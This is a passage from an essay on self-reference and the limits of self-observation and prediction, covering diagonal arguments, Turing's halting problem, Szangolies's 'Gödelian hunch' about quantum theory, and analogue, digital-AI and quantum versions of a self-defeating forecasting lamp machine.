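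The diagonal argument also shows that if a table contains every assignment of a certain kind, then every rule of that kind must leave some value unchanged. Yanofsky uses this result to derive the recursion theorem, which lets a program print its own source code because the code is a fixed text. Printing the code doesn't give the program its complete current state, which also includes memory that changes as it prints.

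### Does self-reference matter?

The observer in the table has three states, so it can test for at most three properties. But three states have $2^3 = 8$ possible yes-or-no properties, so the observer leaves at least five untested. This count is enough to prove Aerts's conclusion for this example. It also explains why an outside device can help, since one with eight settings could test for all eight properties.

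A separate device with only three settings would do no better than the observer does on itself. Yanofsky proves a general version of this, in which the table's rows and columns can be different sets and the reversed entries need not lie on the diagonal, as long as every column has one. He leaves open whether self-reference really plays a role in such proofs. For a finite observer of this kind, self-reference seems to matter only because an observer that examines itself can't have more states than the thing it examines.

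Self-reference does matter in a theorem of Wolpert's about devices that answer yes-or-no questions. To observe a variable, such a device must have, for each value the variable can take, a setting that guarantees a correct answer to the question "does the variable have this value?"

When the variable is the device's own answer, one of the questions is "is the answer 'no'?", and a correct device would have to answer "yes" exactly when it answers "no". Adding more settings would not help. Wolpert notes that the limits apply even to oracles, imaginary devices that can answer questions no program can. The limit in this example is very narrow, because anyone else can see which answer the device gave.

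Breuer's theorem does not fit the scheme, because its proof never reverses an answer. The no-cloning theorem fits even less well. Line 1 of the scheme uses each thing twice, as the row and as the column, and Szangolies points out that for physical states this amounts to making a copy. The no-cloning theorem rules out this step for unknown quantum states.

### Disturbance in place of negation

Svozil's argument about self-measurement does fit the scheme, with disturbance as the rule $\alpha$.

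A disturbance that changes every value can still leave the true values recoverable. If a bathroom scale always adds a kilogram, its owner can subtract it. The scheme proves that some assignment is missing from the table, but whether the observer can work out the true value depends on what it knows about the disturbance.

The assumption that every measurement changes what it measures is also too strong. In Svozil's example of two coupled pendulums, a very light observer pendulum barely disturbs a very heavy one. He holds that quantum theory rules this out, but a controlled-NOT gate copies a qubit that is in state 0 or state 1 without changing it. Cantor's theorem can't be used to determine which quantum measurements disturb what they measure and which don't.

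### The same states under different laws

The strongest evidence that physics adds limits of its own comes from comparing worlds that differ only in their laws. In the smallest version of the particle model, a particle has three possible positions and three possible momenta, so the object, a single particle, has nine possible states. The probe is two particles, both at position 0 with unknown momenta.

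Gonda and colleagues prove that, under the model's laws, a repeatable measurement with such a probe can reveal only compatible variables. For a single particle, such a measurement can narrow nine possibilities to no fewer than three.

Now keep the same particles, the same probe and the same record, but allow any reversible rearrangement of the states. One such rearrangement writes the object's position and momentum into the positions of the two probe particles, and leaves everything else alone:

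object $(q, p)$, probe positions $(0, 0)$ → object $(q, p)$, probe positions $(q, p)$

The 81 possible starting states lead to 81 different final states, so the process is reversible. It is also repeatable, because the object hasn't changed. The observer now learns exactly which of the nine states the object is in.

Both worlds have the same number of states, and neither contains anything that acts against the record, so the difference must come from the law.

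Starting resources can make the same difference, as a fully known probe does for the half-limit. The Landauer bound depends on the temperature of the surroundings and is a hundred times lower at 3 kelvin than at 300. Even the no-cloning theorem might fail near Deutsch's hypothetical closed timelike line. A lamp machine would defeat its forecast in any of these circumstances, provided someone could still build the reversing switch.

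The premise of the half-limit is a fact about how particles interact, and nobody could derive it from a paradox about sentences. A defender of the logical account could reply that these theorems all follow from their premises by logic, but that is true of any theorem and doesn't make the premises themselves matters of logic.

### Finite machines and counting

All real machines have limited memory, which suggests that a counting argument is enough for them and that diagonal arguments matter only when memory is unlimited.

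Turing's halting theorem shows that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, but the proof assumes unlimited memory. A machine with $N$ bits and no further input has only $2^N$ states. If it is still running after $2^N$ steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same loop forever. An outside computer with room for a copy of the machine and a counter can therefore determine whether the machine will stop. For a three-bit machine, this takes at most eight steps. For a machine with eight gigabytes of memory, the number of steps has about 19 billion digits, so the test would take far too long to finish, though no paradox rules it out. The machine can't run this test on itself, because the copy alone would fill its memory.

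Szangolies cites two undecidable questions from physics that follow the same pattern. Toby Cubitt and others proved that no general procedure can determine whether a material has an energy gap, meaning a minimum energy needed to raise it above its lowest-energy state. Jens Eisert and others proved something similar about whether a certain result can ever occur in a sequence of quantum measurements. Both questions become decidable, at least in principle, if the size of the material or the length of the sequence has an upper limit.

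The lamp machine is an exception. It is finite, and extra storage doesn't help it, but we can still count the machines that share its problem. With two colours, a machine can respond to its screen in four ways: always light red, always light green, light the colour shown, or light the other one. Only the last makes every forecast false. With $n$ colours there are $n^n$ possible responses, of which $(n-1)^n$ make every forecast false. This share is about 35 per cent for ten colours and approaches 37 per cent as $n$ grows.

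The counting account explains a good deal, including Aerts's result for finite observers, but it doesn't explain the cases where a forecast affects what it predicts. Nor does it explain the half-limit and the no-cloning theorem, which hold no matter how much room there is.

### Can self-reference explain quantum uncertainty?

Szangolies uses "Gödelian hunch" for the idea that the peculiarities of quantum theory have a source similar to mathematical incompleteness. He warns that this doesn't mean Gödel's theorem itself causes quantum uncertainty, since the theorem is about arithmetic. He aims to derive two principles that several physicists have used as starting points for rebuilding quantum theory. One is that an observer can obtain only a finite amount of information about a system, and the other is that new information is always available. The two are compatible if new information makes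 old information out of date.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system's state settles every property it could have, and for each property there is a measurement that answers "yes" or "no".
2. Suppose that some program generates the results of each measurement. Make a table with the programs as rows and the states as columns, and reverse the diagonal. The result is a new measurement.
3. If the new measurement had a program in row $n$, measuring state number $n$ would have to give "yes" exactly when it gave "no".
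4. The measurement must still produce a result. (Counting "no result" as a third outcome only leads to a similar contradiction with three values.) Szangolies concludes that the system can't remain in state $n$, so measurement must be able to change a state.
5. An exact state can be written as an endless string of bits, each of which halves the region where the state could lie. Using a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's, that a program can produce only finitely many bits of a random string, Szangolies concludes that an observer can locate a system only to a finite accuracy.

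Line 4 does not follow. The contradiction in line 3 comes from assuming that the table has a row for the new measurement, and without that assumption, no state has to change. A counting argument supports the same conclusion. An endless list of states has more possible properties than there are programs, so lines 1 and 2 can't both be right in any world, quantum or not. The simplest fix is to accept that some of those properties have no measurement.

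The diagonal argument also fails to give a limit for small systems. Szangolies uses Spekkens's toy theory to illustrate limited knowledge, but the theory's simplest system has four states and therefore only 16 possible yes-or-no properties. A short program can generate the results for each of them.

Line 5 treats measuring as if it were computing. Anyone who watches a million coin tosses can write down the results, even though no short program can produce them. The size of the limit is also unspecified, because it contains constants that depend on the choice of computer. In quantum theory, by contrast, the product of the uncertainties in a particle's position and momentum is at least $\hbar/2$, where $\hbar$ is a constant of nature.

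Bohm's theory seems to be a counterexample, because its particles always have exact positions and it still makes the same predictions as quantum theory. Szangolies replies that each result in Bohm's theory can depend on the random starting positions of every particle in the universe, so no program could predict it. This is a fair defence of his claim about prediction, but it gives less support to his further claim that a system can neither have nor lack a certain property, which he compares to superposition.

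His proof relies on the ability to copy any state and on a negation that changes every state, and he recognises that quantum theory has neither. He thinks that removing the contradictions perfect knowledge would cause turns classical physics into quantum theory. But in the classical particle model, an observer with a fully known probe can learn an object's exact state without contradiction.

Szangolies says that he has not reconstructed the whole of quantum theory. Dourdent (2020) develops the hunch differently in *A Gödelian Hunch from Quantum Theory*, finding the structure of the liar paradox in contextuality and treating the measurement problem as one of self-reference. *Epistemic Horizons* (2020) returns to Lawvere's theorem, and its subtitle is a liar sentence in superposition, "This Sentence is $\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(|True\rangle + |False\rangle)$". The resemblance between quantum theory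 and the liar paradox is interesting, but they could share a logical form without one explaining the other.

### A digital model

The physical limits on copying and erasing bits hardly matter for an AI model on ordinary digital hardware. Nearly all the limits on how well it can record or predict itself come from counting and negation. A large model's weights are too big to fit in its context. If someone asks the model to predict its next answer and then to give a different one, its prediction fails however large its context is.

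Engineers can use snapshots to look for a forecast that will stay correct after the model is told it. Suppose the model has to answer "yes" or "no". The engineers restore two copies from the same snapshot, tell one that it will say "yes" and the other that it will say "no", and see how each answers. If either copy answers as forecast, the engineers can announce that forecast to the original and it will come true, provided the software reproduces its calculations exactly. If both copies give the opposite answer, no announced forecast can succeed.

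### An analogue device

An analogue machine may be unable to make some forecasts false. If one lamp on a dimmer replaces the two lamps, the screen can forecast any brightness $b$ between 0 and 1, and the machine then sets the lamp to $1 - b$. A forecast of 0.5 comes true, because $1 - 0.5$ is also 0.5.

A correct forecast is also possible for any response $h(b)$ that varies continuously. The difference $h(b) - b$ can't be negative when $b$ is 0 or positive when $b$ is 1, so it must be zero for some $b$ from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct. Yanofsky allows for such cases when he notes that requiring rules to preserve additional structure leaves fewer to choose from. Here the structure is continuity, and it rules out every $\alpha$ that the diagonal argument could use.

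Even when logic allows a correct forecast, noise can prevent a system from producing it. Suppose an amplifier moves the lamp's brightness away from 0.5 by a thousand times the forecast's distance from 0.5, in the opposite direction. A forecast of exactly 0.5 is still correct, but an error of 0.0001 on the screen shifts the brightness by 0.1. Counting the different values a cell can store also requires physics, because the number depends on how noisy the cell is.

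### A program on a quantum computer

A quantum computer might also seem to escape the lamp machine's difficulty. Szangolies, who credits the point to Svozil, notes that the operation that swaps $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ leaves the superposition $(|0\rangle + |1\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$ unchanged, so this superposition looks like a forecast that the reversing switch can't falsify.

But a forecast and the event it concerns need separate qubits. Let one qubit be the screen and another the lamp, which starts at 0. The reversing switch is a controlled-NOT gate from the screen to the lamp, followed by a swap of 0 and 1 on the lamp. If the screen starts in the superposition, the result is

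$$\frac{|01\rangle + |10\rangle}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Anyone who reads both qubits always finds opposite values. The superposition survives only if the machine applies the swap to the screen itself, which leaves no separate lamp to predict.

A quantum program cannot copy an unknown qubit, however much memory it has, because quantum mechanics is linear. But anyone can copy the program's list of gates and feed it into another program. Turing's argument therefore applies to quantum programs too. If they had unlimited memory, no general procedure could tell which of them would ever stop.
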